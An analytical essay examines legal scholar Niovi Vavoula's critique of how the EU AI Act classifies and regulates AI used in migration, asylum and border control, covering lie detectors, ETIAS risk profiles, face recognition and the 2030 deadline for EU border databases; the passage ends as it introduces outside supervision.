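# Niovi Vavoula's critique of the EU AI Act's rules on migration, asylum and borders

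## Vavoula's argument and the rules it addresses

Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, studies the databases and automated tools that European states use to control migration. In *Regulating AI at Europe’s Borders* (2024), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, she criticises how the EU's AI Act treats those tools. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Vavoula argues that the legislators misclassified some border technologies, left others off the list, and exempted border authorities from safeguards that bind most other users of AI. She concludes that these flaws together legitimise a separate, security-driven treatment of migrants and refugees and shield it from public scrutiny.

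Vavoula makes two claims. The first is that the Act gives third-country nationals, meaning people who are not citizens of an EU member state, weaker safeguards than others, which anyone can check against its articles. The second is that nothing justifies the gap. This is harder to establish because immigration law exists to treat citizens and foreigners differently, and Vavoula herself calls discrimination between the two inherent in the field. Her case therefore depends on the point that a state's right to refuse a foreigner entry where it could not refuse a citizen does not entitle it to judge the foreigner with a less carefully checked AI system.

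### Her career and writings

Vavoula completed her doctorate at Queen Mary University of London in 2017 and taught migration and security law there from 2018 until February 2024, when she moved to the University of Luxembourg, according to the latter's notice *Niovi Vavoula joins FDEF as an Associate Professor* (2024). She is now Associate Professor and Chair in Cyber Policy. Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence funds the chair, according to her university profile. She has also advised the European Parliament, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and civil society groups, including the refugee organisation ECRE.

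Her argument about AI grew out of earlier work on privacy, including a 2022 monograph on the EU's immigration databases. The 2021 article *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Schengen Borders*, in the *European Journal of Migration and Law*, covered automated processing, profiling and facial recognition in what its subtitle called an "era of techno-solutionism". In two Verfassungsblog posts of May 2023, she and a co-author discussed what *Ligue des droits humains*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on airline passenger data, means for the screening of travellers. The December 2024 post went through the AI Act's migration provisions one by one. A year later, *Afterword* (2025), also on Verfassungsblog, closed a symposium on algorithmic fairness for asylum seekers and refugees.

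*Extrajudicial and judicial remedies in algorithm-assisted decision-making*, which Vavoula wrote with Alexandra Karaiskou, is the longest treatment of what applicants can do about a refusal. The *Common Market Law Review* published it in April 2026. A further article on the AI Act, the databases and the EU's migration agencies, *The Tr-AI-nsformation of EU Migration, Asylum and Border Management*, is still listed as "in press" in her university's repository. She also published a book chapter on the same three subjects in 2025.

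### The Act's risk tiers

The AI Act sorts systems by the risk their use carries. Article 5 bans the practices in the highest risk category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes these practices in its recitals as "particularly harmful and abusive". They include scoring people on their general social behaviour when the score causes them to suffer in unrelated settings.

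The next class is high-risk systems, which the Act allows on conditions. Another contributor to the same Verfassungsblog debate lists these conditions as rules on risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, and registration in an EU database. Some of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and some on the deployer, the body that uses it, such as a border authority. The two lower classes are limited-risk systems, where the main duty is disclosure (a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine), and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, for which the Act adds almost no duties.

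A border tool that is not classed as high-risk is exempt from all the duties that come with that class, though EU data protection law still governs any personal data it handles. Vavoula therefore focuses much of her critique on which tools the Act lists and which it leaves out.

A system can count as high-risk under the AI Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Border systems qualify through Annex III. Under Article 6 as amended, the duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. The legislators said they amended the timetable because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

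### The four high-risk uses at the border

Point 7 of Annex III covers AI systems used in migration, asylum and border control only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". An authority that wants to use a lie detector therefore needs a legal basis other than the list itself. All four entries concern systems used by public authorities or EU bodies, or on their behalf, so they can cover a private contractor that processes visa applications for a consulate.

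The examples below come from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a public guidance site. They follow draft guidelines that the Commission published for comment in May 2026 and have only a draft's authority.

- **(a) Polygraphs or similar tools.** A border guard interviews a traveller at an airport while a system analyses the traveller's words and body language and gives the guard an indicator of credibility. A tool that merely transcribes the interview is outside the entry.
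- **(b) Assessing a risk posed by a person who intends to enter or has entered a member state**, including a security risk, a risk of irregular migration or a health risk. A system might combine someone's travel history with watchlist matches into a score, which a guard then uses to decide on a second check.
- **(c) Helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints**, including judgments about how reliable the evidence is. One example is software that analyses recorded speech to suggest which region an asylum seeker comes from. Germany's dialect recognition system, DIAS, is a tool of this kind.
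- **(d) Detecting, recognising or identifying people in the context of migration, asylum or border control**, except for the verification of travel documents. Live facial recognition at a crossing point, with a search of connected databases, falls here.

Vavoula's summary of entry (d) names surveillance towers and the Automatic Identification System, which tracks ships, but the text of the law mentions neither. The Service Desk agrees that the entry covers towers if the system flags human presence so that a patrol can respond. It excludes systems that look for people in distress solely to coordinate a rescue. Ship tracking is more doubtful, because the entry refers to natural persons and the Service Desk's maritime example is a system that detects and tracks people.

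The exception for travel documents is also narrower than it looks. Software that detects forged passports falls outside entry (d), but the Service Desk places such software under entry (c) when an official uses it as a step in deciding a visa or asylum application. The same program could therefore be high-risk in a consulate but not at a passport booth. Entry (c) does not mention travel authorisations, but the Service Desk places the risk flags attached to them under entry (b).

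Annex III has a separate point for law enforcement, which lists police polygraphs in almost the same words, so on this item a foreigner at the border is in the same class as a suspect in a police station. Vavoula would probably not find this reassuring, because part of her complaint is that the Act treats migration and policing as one field. The two share exceptions, such as a non-public register, and people who have only asked for a visa fall under rules made for criminal investigation. Others have described the same merger outside AI. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites Didier Bigo's term "security continuum", which refers to the habit of linking irregular migration with crime and terrorism, and the related idea of "crimmigration" in Juliet Stumpf's work.

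### The six databases

Much of the AI that worries Vavoula belongs to the EU's large-scale IT systems, the central databases on foreigners and border crossings. Annex X of the AI Act lists the laws that set them up. There are six, and three were already running when she wrote in December 2024:

- The Schengen Information System (SIS) circulates alerts among national authorities, for example on wanted people and on foreigners whom a state has ordered to leave.
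- The Visa Information System (VIS) holds the data of visa applicants, and its revised rules extend it to risk profiling.
- Eurodac stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers, which lets a state see whether someone has already applied elsewhere.

The Entry/Exit System (EES) had not yet started at that point, but it has since. It records the border crossings of non-EU nationals, along with their facial scans and fingerprints. Corry (2026) reports in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that a formal 150-day grace period ended on 6 September 2026. However, nine countries are allowed to delay the full biometric checks. Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, describes this permission as informal and without an end date, although Brussels had earlier insisted that there would be no extension.

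The European Criminal Record Information System for Third-country Nationals (ECRIS-TCN) is meant to show which member states have convicted a given foreigner. In 2024, Vavoula listed it as forthcoming.

Her argument relies most on the last of the six, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen visa-exempt travellers before they set out. According to the Government of the Netherlands, people from 59 countries will need an ETIAS authorisation, valid for up to three years, for short stays in 30 European countries. The launch has been delayed repeatedly. In July 2026 the Commission told the consumer organisation Which? only that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", and in August Euronews reported another, indefinite delay. The application portal had not opened by mid-October, a delay that Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again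 as border control warns of scam sites*, attributed to the Entry/Exit System. According to Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, a launch before the end of the year had become unlikely.

Nobody has yet received an ETIAS refusal, so Vavoula's account of the system is an interpretation of its legislation, and her expectations about how officials will handle its results are forecasts. It still makes sense to object to the system's design before it screens anyone.

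Interoperability, the set of legal and technical links that lets authorities search and analyse these databases together, makes errors more serious because an error in one database can affect a decision based on another. AI components of the databases that are in use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act.

### What AI could improve, and who bears the risk

Vavoula sees potential benefits in using AI in migration and does not argue that states should exclude it. Officials in this field have wide discretion and can decide similar cases differently. In the 2024 post, she accepts that AI could make decisions more neutral, objective and standardised, and so reduce discriminatory treatment of foreigners. It could also speed up decisions on visas, residence permits, travel authorisations and asylum, provide policymakers with better evidence, and give states early warning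 to prepare reception places before people arrive. The *Afterword* adds that AI could reveal hidden biases in the system and curb arbitrary decisions.

Vavoula worries that AI tools that were supposed to remove bias can reproduce it. A model trained on past decisions learns the prejudices in them, and engineers may add their own. A model can also discriminate indirectly, when a variable that looks neutral correlates with race or gender. These problems are not specific to borders, so Vavoula needs a further argument to explain why foreigners should be in greater danger than, say, citizens who apply for a loan.

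Vavoula argues that foreigners are already in a weaker position than EU citizens. Governments widely regard migration as a security matter and, she writes, use it as a testing ground for the most controversial technologies. Secrecy makes this worse, because people can hardly contest a decision if they don't know how the authority reached it. She also notes, summarising Dukovic and Costello's symposium contribution, that people who apply for visas online are increasingly responsible for the quality of data that linked systems then process automatically.

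The legislators accept the first of these reasons. The post cites "Recital 39" for the statement that border AI affects people who are often particularly vulnerable and who depend on what the authorities decide. In the adopted Act, this passage is in Recital 60. The older number seems to come from the draft, where an amendment by the MEP Samira Rafaela would have added a clause on migration as Recital 39a. The adopted recital goes further than Vavoula's quotation, adding that states must in no circumstances use such systems to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, the rule against sending people back to persecution. However, a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. Vavoula and the legislators therefore agree that these people are vulnerable but disagree about what protection their vulnerability calls for.

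Where the software only advises and an official decides, Vavoula considers human review a significant safeguard, but she doubts that it will catch enough errors. The *Afterword* distinguishes three ways in which it can fail. Under automation bias, officials tend to favour whatever the machine suggests. Under selective adherence, they examine a file more closely when the result contradicts their prejudices and accept the result when it confirms them. Under anchoring, the first piece of evidence an official sees, usually the automated output, influences how they read everything after it. Gugliotta and Elbi (2024), in *Will AI “Subtly” Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, similarly argue that caseworkers using ETIAS and VIS may come to question the recommendations less and less. The concern is not confined to the Commission's critics, since Gugliotta worked in its migration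 department.

Neither of Vavoula's two posts gives error rates for the tools or for unaided officials. Both figures are needed to tell how large these effects would be and whether a biased human using a biased machine does worse than the biased human alone. Her objection on asylum is stronger because it does not depend on error rates. An asylum claim depends on whether the particular applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. A system trained on past cases estimates how people with similar features have fared, and an official who relies on it may end up judging the claim by that estimate instead. Vavoula warns that this would redraft the definition of a refugee, and a more accurate model would not remove that danger.

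## What the Act bans, lists and leaves out at the border

### Emotion recognition and lie detectors

Article 5 of the AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not extend to borders, so a border force may use such software on travellers if another law permits it. The Act classifies lie detectors used at the border as high-risk systems. In her Verfassungsblog post, Vavoula calls emotion recognition the most prominent case of wrong classification. She argues that Article 5 should have banned it entirely, because emotions take their meaning from culture and a face does not reveal what a person feels. She adds that using such tools at the border would reinforce a racialised suspicion of foreigners.

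The EU has already spent €4.5 million on an experiment of this kind, a research project called iBorderCtrl that ended in 2019. Dumbrava writes in *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* (2021), a research paper for the European Parliament, that the traveller answered questions from an animated border guard while software looked for "biomarkers of deceit", small involuntary signs such as a blink of the left eye, a reddening face or a turn of the head. Evelien Brouwer, a scholar of migration law, adds in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control. Shortcomings in Safeguarding Fundamental Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the interview took place before travel and that the software could turn the signs into a risk score.

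The project ran pilots at land crossings in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, and its researchers reported that the tool detected deception and truthfulness with 73–75% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, the tool would label about a quarter of honest travellers as liars. The figure is also weak evidence of how the tool would perform at real borders. Dumbrava reports that Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, obtained documents showing that no real travellers took part in the Greek trials. Volunteers who lie on instruction have much less to lose than travellers who fear being turned back.

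Outsiders cannot check much of this. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, went to court to obtain the project's documents from the EU agency that had funded it. The Court of Justice accepted that the project partners' commercial interests justified limiting disclosure, as Brouwer recounts.

The scientific case against reading emotions from faces is strong, but Vavoula slightly overstates it when she writes that there is no link between face and feeling. Dumbrava summarises a 2019 literature review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that people do not reliably show a given emotion with the same facial movements, that a given movement can express more than one emotion, and that most research takes too little account of culture and context. A scowl, for example, may come from anger, concentration or bad light. These findings show that the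 link is loose and variable. Vavoula doesn't need the stronger claim, because a loose link is already too weak a basis for an entry decision.

The legislators accepted this evidence in Recital 44 of the Act, which repeats the three weaknesses almost word for word. They then justified the ban at work and in education by the imbalance of power in those settings. An asylum authority probably has at least as much power over an applicant as any employer has over a worker. Vavoula does not cite the recital in her post, but it gives her the best argument available, because the legislators' reasons apply at least as well at the border, which they left out of the ban.

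The main reply to Vavoula's case for a ban is that high-risk status is strict. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), border lie detectors count as high-risk even where a human takes the final decision, and their providers cannot use the Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. A lie detector that reads emotion from faces would also count as a biometric system and need an outside conformity assessment. One as weak as iBorderCtrl's might never pass. Yet the same guidelines give "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias" as a reason for the classification. Risk management makes sense for a tool whose errors engineers can reduce, but better engineering won't help if faces don't show whether someone is lying. On this point, Vavoula's case for a ban is more convincing.

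Vavoula's proposed ban would not cover a program that judged truthfulness only from the wording of a transcript, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Legislators who wanted to stop lie detection at borders would therefore have to ban it by name.

### Risk profiles

ETIAS and the revised VIS will compare each application with existing records to find people the authorities already know, and with risk profiles to find people the authorities know nothing about. In *Extrajudicial and judicial remedies in algorithm-assisted decision-making*, Karaiskou and Vavoula describe how officials make the ETIAS profiles.

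The European Commission specifies what counts as a security, irregular migration or epidemic risk. It relies on statistics about groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal, and on information from member states and health bodies. The ETIAS Central Unit, which belongs to the EU border agency Frontex, then writes screening rules that tie those risks to traits. The rules may use age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation group. Suppose young male builders from one city had overstayed unusually often. A rule could then flag the next young male builder from that city, even if he had never been to Europe. The risks and their indicators must be revised at least every six months. VIS uses the same traits except education, and adds the purpose of the trip, the country of destination and the country of first entry.

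Whether this involves AI at all is disputed. Brouwer writes that the ETIAS comparison has not involved AI so far, since the Act covers systems that infer something from data, and a fixed rule only applies what someone has written into it. Karaiskou and Vavoula expect AI to be used at an earlier stage, to search the EU's statistics repository for patterns on which to base the rules. The Court of Justice limited such uses in *Ligue des droits humains*, which ruled out self-learning systems for setting the risk criteria used on airline passengers. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, splitting the work between two systems does not avoid the high-risk classification. If an AI system finds group patterns and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named travellers, the two together count as one high-risk system, even if neither would alone.

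Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. It does not stop the profiling of likely overstayers, because that predicts compliance with immigration rules rather than crime. An official must also examine the individual case after a hit, so a state can argue that the assessment never rests on the profile alone. It is less clear whether the ban covers profiling for security risks. Brouwer argues that it matters whenever a state refuses a visa or entry on grounds of public policy or internal security, and the European Commission accepts that tools which predict criminal behaviour at borders may fall under it. The ban's limits fit poorly with recital 42, which says people should be judged on their actual behaviour and lists nationality and place of residence, both ETIAS indicators, among the traits that should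 never suffice.

Karaiskou and Vavoula raise three objections to the profiles. The first is that data mining finds correlations without explaining them. It may show that a group overstayed more often in the past, but without knowing why, officials have no reason to expect the pattern to continue when circumstances change. Refusal rates are a particularly poor guide because they partly reflect officials' past prejudices. A group that officials distrusted can become the target of a rule that brings its members more scrutiny and perhaps more refusals.

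Their second objection is that permitted traits can act as proxies for forbidden ones. The ETIAS legislation forbids indicators based on race, ethnic origin or religion, but occupation can reveal these where many members of a minority work in one trade, as Dumbrava notes the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has warned. Nationality, age, sex, city and job can also reveal a person's social origin when combined.

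The third objection, like Vavoula's on asylum, applies even if the statistics are accurate, because profiling means judging people by what others like them have done. Someone who has broken no rule starts under suspicion and may have to disclose more about their private life to dispel it.

The authors also expect many false alarms. In a made-up example, not based on ETIAS data, 1,000 of 1,000,000 applicants are real risks. A system that detects 90% of them finds 900. If it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 999,000, it flags 49,950 harmless people. Because real risks are so rare, this system would be right about only 900 of the 50,850 people it flags, or fewer than one in fifty, even though it performs well by most standards.

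A defender of profiling could point out that officials who review only the hits look at about 5% of applications and find 90% of the real risks, and that a flagged applicant is about eighteen times as likely to be a real risk as one picked at random. They could add that immigration law sorted people by nationality long before it used software, since a person's passport determines whether they need a visa. These arguments fairly answer the charge that the profiles are useless, but they do less to justify the burden on the 49,950 applicants wrongly flagged. Those applicants would share nationalities, ages and jobs, so the same groups would face delays and questions year after year.

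The United Kingdom has tried something similar. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that from 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that took nationality into account to sort visa applicants into three risk levels. Applicants of certain nationalities received higher scores and therefore closer scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory and opaque. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

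Karaiskou and Vavoula write that the UK tool and a similar one for deportations in New Zealand "were found to be discriminatory". This overstates the British case, because no court ruled on it. The case does show that a tool which only allocates files can still determine whose application gets a hostile reading. The AI Act would not forbid an EU version. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay, using nationality and similar proxies. Such a system would be illegal only if it amounted to general social scoring.

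Vavoula's position on profiling is milder than that of the campaigns she has joined. In December 2022 she supported and signed *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, a joint statement from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups. The signatories demanded a ban on automated risk assessment and profiling in migration as "inherently discriminatory". The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition began two months later. In its statement on the final Act, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, the coalition complains that the legislators "refused to ban" such systems, and lists her as part of the coalition. But in her own 2024 post the full ban she demands is for emotion recognition, and in the article with Karaiskou she treats profiling as something that will happen and asks how applicants can challenge the results. A reader can therefore reject the coalition's ban and still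 accept most of what she has written about profiling.

### Migration forecasts

Some AI systems forecast migration movements and border crossings without assessing individuals. The European Parliament wanted to list these systems as high-risk, but the final Act does not, which Vavoula regards as a significant gap in Annex III.

Migration forecasts have a humanitarian use. The EU's asylum agency built an early warning system that applied machine learning to data on conflicts and other disruptive events to predict how many asylum applications member states should expect. Vavoula counts such early warning among AI's benefits, but points out that a government can use the same forecast to decide where to send patrols, or which neighbouring country to pay to stop people on the way. Fathallah (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* that prediction extends border enforcement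 in time, since authorities can act against people who have not yet set out.

The data behind a forecast can also be a problem. The asylum agency used to analyse posts by migrant communities on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, temporarily banned the resulting reports because they had no clear legal basis and might lead people to censor themselves online, Dumbrava writes. Data protection law stopped this practice before the AI Act existed, but it helps little when a system uses only anonymous data.

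The argument for leaving forecasts off the list is that Annex III targets systems that affect decisions about particular people. A prediction that 20,000 people will cross a sea route doesn't determine whether any particular person may enter. The European Commission follows this reasoning in its draft, and puts a forecast back on the list once an authority uses it to flag a named traveller. But this distinction excludes a lot. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system that flags an incoming group as a health risk, and so triggers quarantine for everyone on a flight, stays off the list because it singles nobody out. A patrol that turns back every boat on a predicted route also singles nobody out, but the people on board still lose their chance to claim asylum.

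Still, Vavoula's remedy addresses only half of her complaint. High-risk duties would push providers towards better data and more accurate predictions, which would help with reception planning, where a bad forecast leaves people without shelter. They would do little against pushbacks, because a government that wants to stop arrivals can do so more effectively with an accurate forecast. The 2022 EDRi statement therefore called for both high-risk status for forecasting in general and a ban on its use to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". The ban addresses the harm directly, but a regulator would have trouble enforcing it because the same forecast can go to both the reception office and the coastguard.

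### Face recognition and other biometrics

The Act classes identification at the border, which searches for a face among many records, as high-risk, but not verification, which checks a traveller against one passport or file. Entry (d) of point 7 covers biometric identification, as Vavoula correctly reports, although the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition claimed in its EDRi statement that the list leaves it out. Vavoula argues that verification can discriminate too, and that identification in migration needs its own rules because officers may treat skin colour or ethnicity as a sign of migration status when they choose whom to check. She does not say what those rules should contain.

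Verification can reasonably be treated more lightly than identification, because if a gate rejects a traveller, a guard can look at her passport. Errors in identification are harder to correct and add up quickly. The Entry/Exit System's specifications allow a false match in up to 0.1% of searches by face, which Dumbrava converts into 1,000 wrongly matched people for every million searches. But the evidence supports Vavoula on discrimination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found bias in most of them, and studies have repeatedly found lower accuracy for women and for people with darker skin. Even when a gate is used only for verification, if it fails more often for some travellers, it will send them to a guard more often.

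Article 14(5) adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Recital 73 justifies the exception only by the "specificities" of these areas. Vavoula objects that nobody has explained what these are, and that a false match here can lead to detention, a refusal of protection or removal from the country.

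The waiver may exist for practical reasons, since a small crossing at night may have one officer on duty and a second check on every match at a busy airport would lengthen the queues. But the same recital says that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it can be enough for the system's logs to record the two confirmations, so the check is hard to call disproportionate. A narrower exception would also have addressed the practical problems, for example by allowing one officer to let a traveller through but requiring two before a match could count against anyone. The waiver applies only if a law provides for it, so member states can still decline to use it.

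Article 5 bans law enforcement from using live face recognition in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for missing persons or specific victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects. Vavoula's last fear is that states could misuse any of these exceptions to justify mass surveillance of migrants, because people who arrive by sea may be trafficking victims, their boats may be unsafe, and states largely treat breaches of immigration law as crimes.

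The exception for suspects is much narrower than her post suggests. Her quotation omits the words that limit it to offences listed in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years. That list includes terrorism, murder, rape and human trafficking, but not irregular entry or even migrant smuggling. The exception for victims requires a targeted search for specific people, so scanning a beach for anyone who might have been trafficked would not qualify. A judge or an independent administrative authority must also approve the use in advance, and Vavoula reasonably insists that a police body should not count as independent. The exceptions could still be used as a pretext, because a camera looking for one named trafficker has to scan every face that passes it.

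The definition of a public space leaves a larger gap. Recital 19 excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban does not apply at the passport booth and a state needs no exception there. The European Commission treats an airport's common areas as public, but not its passport control zone. It normally counts a street that leads to a crossing point, or a forest near the border, as public. Fathallah describes the result as "unregulated use", which overstates it, because live face recognition in a control zone would probably still be high-risk. Even in public spaces, the ban covers only law enforcement, so a state that treats irregular entry as an administrative matter could argue that the ban does not apply to its cameras. Stricter limits on the three exceptions would not change any of this. Vavoula and the other signatories of the 2022 EDRi statement had asked for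 a ban on remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities, which would have closed the gap.

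## EU border databases and the 2030 deadline

Article 111(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems that are components of the EU's six large-scale migration databases or of the interoperability links between them. A component that is on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 does not have to comply with the Act until 31 December 2030.

The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that two obligations apply before the 2030 deadline. The Article 5 bans already apply to the databases, and anyone evaluating a database must take the Act's requirements into account. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing and border control, therefore slightly overstates the rule by calling it "a total exemption from the law until 2030". The difference is small in practice because few of the bans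 apply at the border.

The European Commission's original proposal contained a wider exemption that kept the databases outside the Act, according to Vavoula (2024) in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the “Human over the Loop”*, an article in the journal European Papers. The European Parliament pressed for a date by which they must comply. In her Verfassungsblog post, Vavoula calls the resulting phase-in "understandable", because the interoperability links were still being built and were not due to be finished until 2027. She may concede too much here, since engineers can usually build testing, logging and human oversight into an unfinished system more cheaply than they can add them to one that already handles millions of applications.

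### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, did not change the databases' 2030 deadline in Article 111(1), but it moved the general date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This delay for other systems reduced the databases' extra time from about four years and five months to about three years and one month.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), the transitional rule for other high-risk systems, and this seems to have loosened the rules for some database components too. If eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, starts a new face-matching component in June 2027, the component has until 31 December 2030 to comply. If the component is first supplied and started in October 2027, it misses the cut-off in paragraph 1 but appears to fall under paragraph 2, which gives systems meant for public authorities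 until 2 August 2030, or less time if their design changes significantly. Before the Omnibus, the October component would have had to comply at once, as one that starts in January 2028 still must.

Paragraph 2 also covers national systems. A visa-scoring tool that a member state starts using before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, so the databases get only five months more than other public systems already in use. Paragraph 1 gives the databases a larger advantage because it does not mention design changes, so eu-LISA could argue that it may overhaul an old component and keep the later deadline.

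The comparison with the private sector fits poorly with Vavoula's claim that foreigners are treated worse. Statewatch points out that the 2030 deadline in paragraph 2 does not apply to private operators. Every AI component of the databases must eventually comply, but a bank's old credit-scoring system may never have to unless the bank changes its design significantly.

### Whether the databases contain AI

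The deadline for AI components matters only if the databases have any, and their legislation does not make clear whether they do. Vavoula found no mention of "AI" in any of the laws on the databases and their interoperability, or in the rules that implement them. The ETIAS and VIS laws refer only to "algorithms". Frontex has objected to that word too, insisting that "filtering queries" would be more accurate and that the risk assessment involves no AI. Vavoula cites a reply by Zandstra and Brouwer, who argue that Frontex's position contradicts the wording of the laws and obstructs scrutiny. They are right about the wording, but this does not prove Frontex wrong about AI, because an algorithm made only of fixed rules is not AI under the Act.

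Vavoula takes Article 111 as a sign that AI components are planned for the databases, since legislators would hardly write a transition period for components that nobody planned to build. Her more direct evidence comes from eu-LISA and is strongest for biometrics. The agency has confirmed that its face recognition will rely on AI and that the Entry/Exit System will use machine learning to match biometric data.

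The shared Biometric Matching Service will turn each fingerprint or face into a template, a mathematical description of selected features, and compare it with templates from every database except ETIAS, which holds no biometric data. The service will handle both identification and verification, but the Act classes only identification as high-risk.

The Multiple Identity Detector is harder to classify. It looks for people who appear in the databases under more than one identity, and links their records:

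- A white link means that the records belong to the same person.
- A yellow link means that the identity is unclear and an official must check it by hand.
- A green link means that the official found two different people, such as twins.
- A red link means identity fraud.

Vavoula suggests that the detector could use AI to compare names and dates, but the rules she describes make this seem unnecessary. The Commission has exhaustively listed what counts as similar, including known transliterations, swapped first and last names, and inverted days and months. A program could apply that list without machine learning. But where a record includes a face or fingerprint, the detector relies on the matching service, so it uses AI at least indirectly.

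The detector's legal class depends on whether its work counts as profiling or identification. If it profiles people as possible fraudsters, it is always high-risk. If it only helps to identify them, its provider might be able to take it off the high-risk list as a tool for a narrow or preparatory task. Vavoula calls it a hybrid and leaves the question open. The answer matters a great deal to travellers, because a spelling mistake can produce a yellow link that a hurried official then marks red.

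### The statistics repository

Vavoula's main example of what can go wrong before 2030 is the Common Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS). It will receive statistics from the databases, the matching service and the identity detector, and produce automated and customisable reports. In its slides, the European Commission (2024) planned access for 2027, with monthly statistics drawn from Eurodac, VIS, ETIAS and the Entry/Exit System together.

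eu-LISA's *AI in CRRS in the Context of ETIAS and Revised VIS* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how AI could use this material. The study, written by consultants, was not public when Vavoula cited it but is now on Statewatch's website. The repository would hold data on overstayers and on people refused entry. An algorithm would group past travellers by shared characteristics and look for groups linked to security, irregular migration or epidemic risks. Frontex's ETIAS unit could then turn a group's characteristics into a screening rule. A second use of AI would be to search text uploaded by officials for features that risky groups share.

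The study describes four further uses of AI in ETIAS. AI would test a draft profile against past applications, look for correlations between profiles, propose revisions to profiles already in use, and help officials verify hits. The seventh use is a chatbot. The consultants list "unbiased decisions" among the benefits, although the system would learn from past refusals, including any prejudice in them.

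None of this shows that the repository uses AI. The study states that it does not reflect eu-LISA's position or future decisions, and that any deployment would first require detailed design work. Undated eu-LISA slides do list the repository under AI "usages", but the same list includes chatbots for ETIAS, which is not yet in operation. Vavoula can reasonably call AI in the repository likely, but her warning concerns a system that eu-LISA may build, not one that already profiles travellers.

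Vavoula argues that data protection law does not apply to the repository, because it may hold only anonymous data, which are not personal data. The authorities that enforce that law therefore cannot use their powers over it either. The AI Act would normally apply, since it covers AI systems whether or not they process personal data, but Article 111 postpones its requirements. She therefore expects the repository to operate as a "regulatory black site" until 2030.

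This argument relies too heavily on the data being anonymous. A law can require anonymity, but whether data are anonymous depends on how easily someone could work out whom they describe. A count of all Brazilians refused entry in a year identifies nobody, but a count of female vets in their sixties from one small town might describe a single person, whom an official with access to the visa records could find. The proposed use of AI increases this risk because an algorithm can't find clusters in national totals and needs detailed combinations of traits, which make people easier to identify.

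If officials could identify people in the repository, its contents would be personal data and the privacy authorities would have jurisdiction, though they could act only if they noticed the problem. The gap Vavoula identifies is therefore widest where eu-LISA anonymises the data well. Good anonymisation would protect the travellers whose records went into the statistics, but not the next applicant who fits the resulting profile. Statewatch's *Frontex and interoperable databases* makes a similar point about Frontex's use of statistics, whose effects are harder to see than those of a refusal at the border but may reach further.

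Supervisors can still examine what happens before and after the analysis. The data are personal until eu-LISA anonymises them, so data protection law should cover the anonymisation itself. The interoperability laws also require an audit of personal data processing at least every four years. The risk indicators that the analysis produces for VIS contain no personal data, according to Parltrack's summary of the VIS reform, but officials process personal data whenever they compare an applicant with these indicators.

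Supervisors may be able to trace a profile back to the repository. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice held that inspections of airline passenger screening may cover the criteria and the databases used. The Advocate General's non-binding opinion also included the databases from which officials draw up the criteria. If the same reasoning applies to ETIAS, a privacy authority investigating a suspicious screening rule could ask which statistics it was based on.

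The gap in supervision is real but narrower than Vavoula's strongest wording suggests. In European Papers she writes that the repository "will not be subject to any supervision", but on Verfassungsblog she writes that it "may not be", which is more accurate. The gap also depends on when eu-LISA adds AI to the repository. If it first does so in 2028, the new tool must comply from its first day, unless the agency can pass it off as a change to an existing component.

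### The human over the loop

Vavoula expects little help from the legislation before 2030, so she considers who could supervise the databases. A "human in the loop" is an official who takes part in the decision, such as the caseworker who checks a hit. Vavoula uses "human over the loop" to mean an outside supervisor of the whole system. She considers three groups of bodies for this role.

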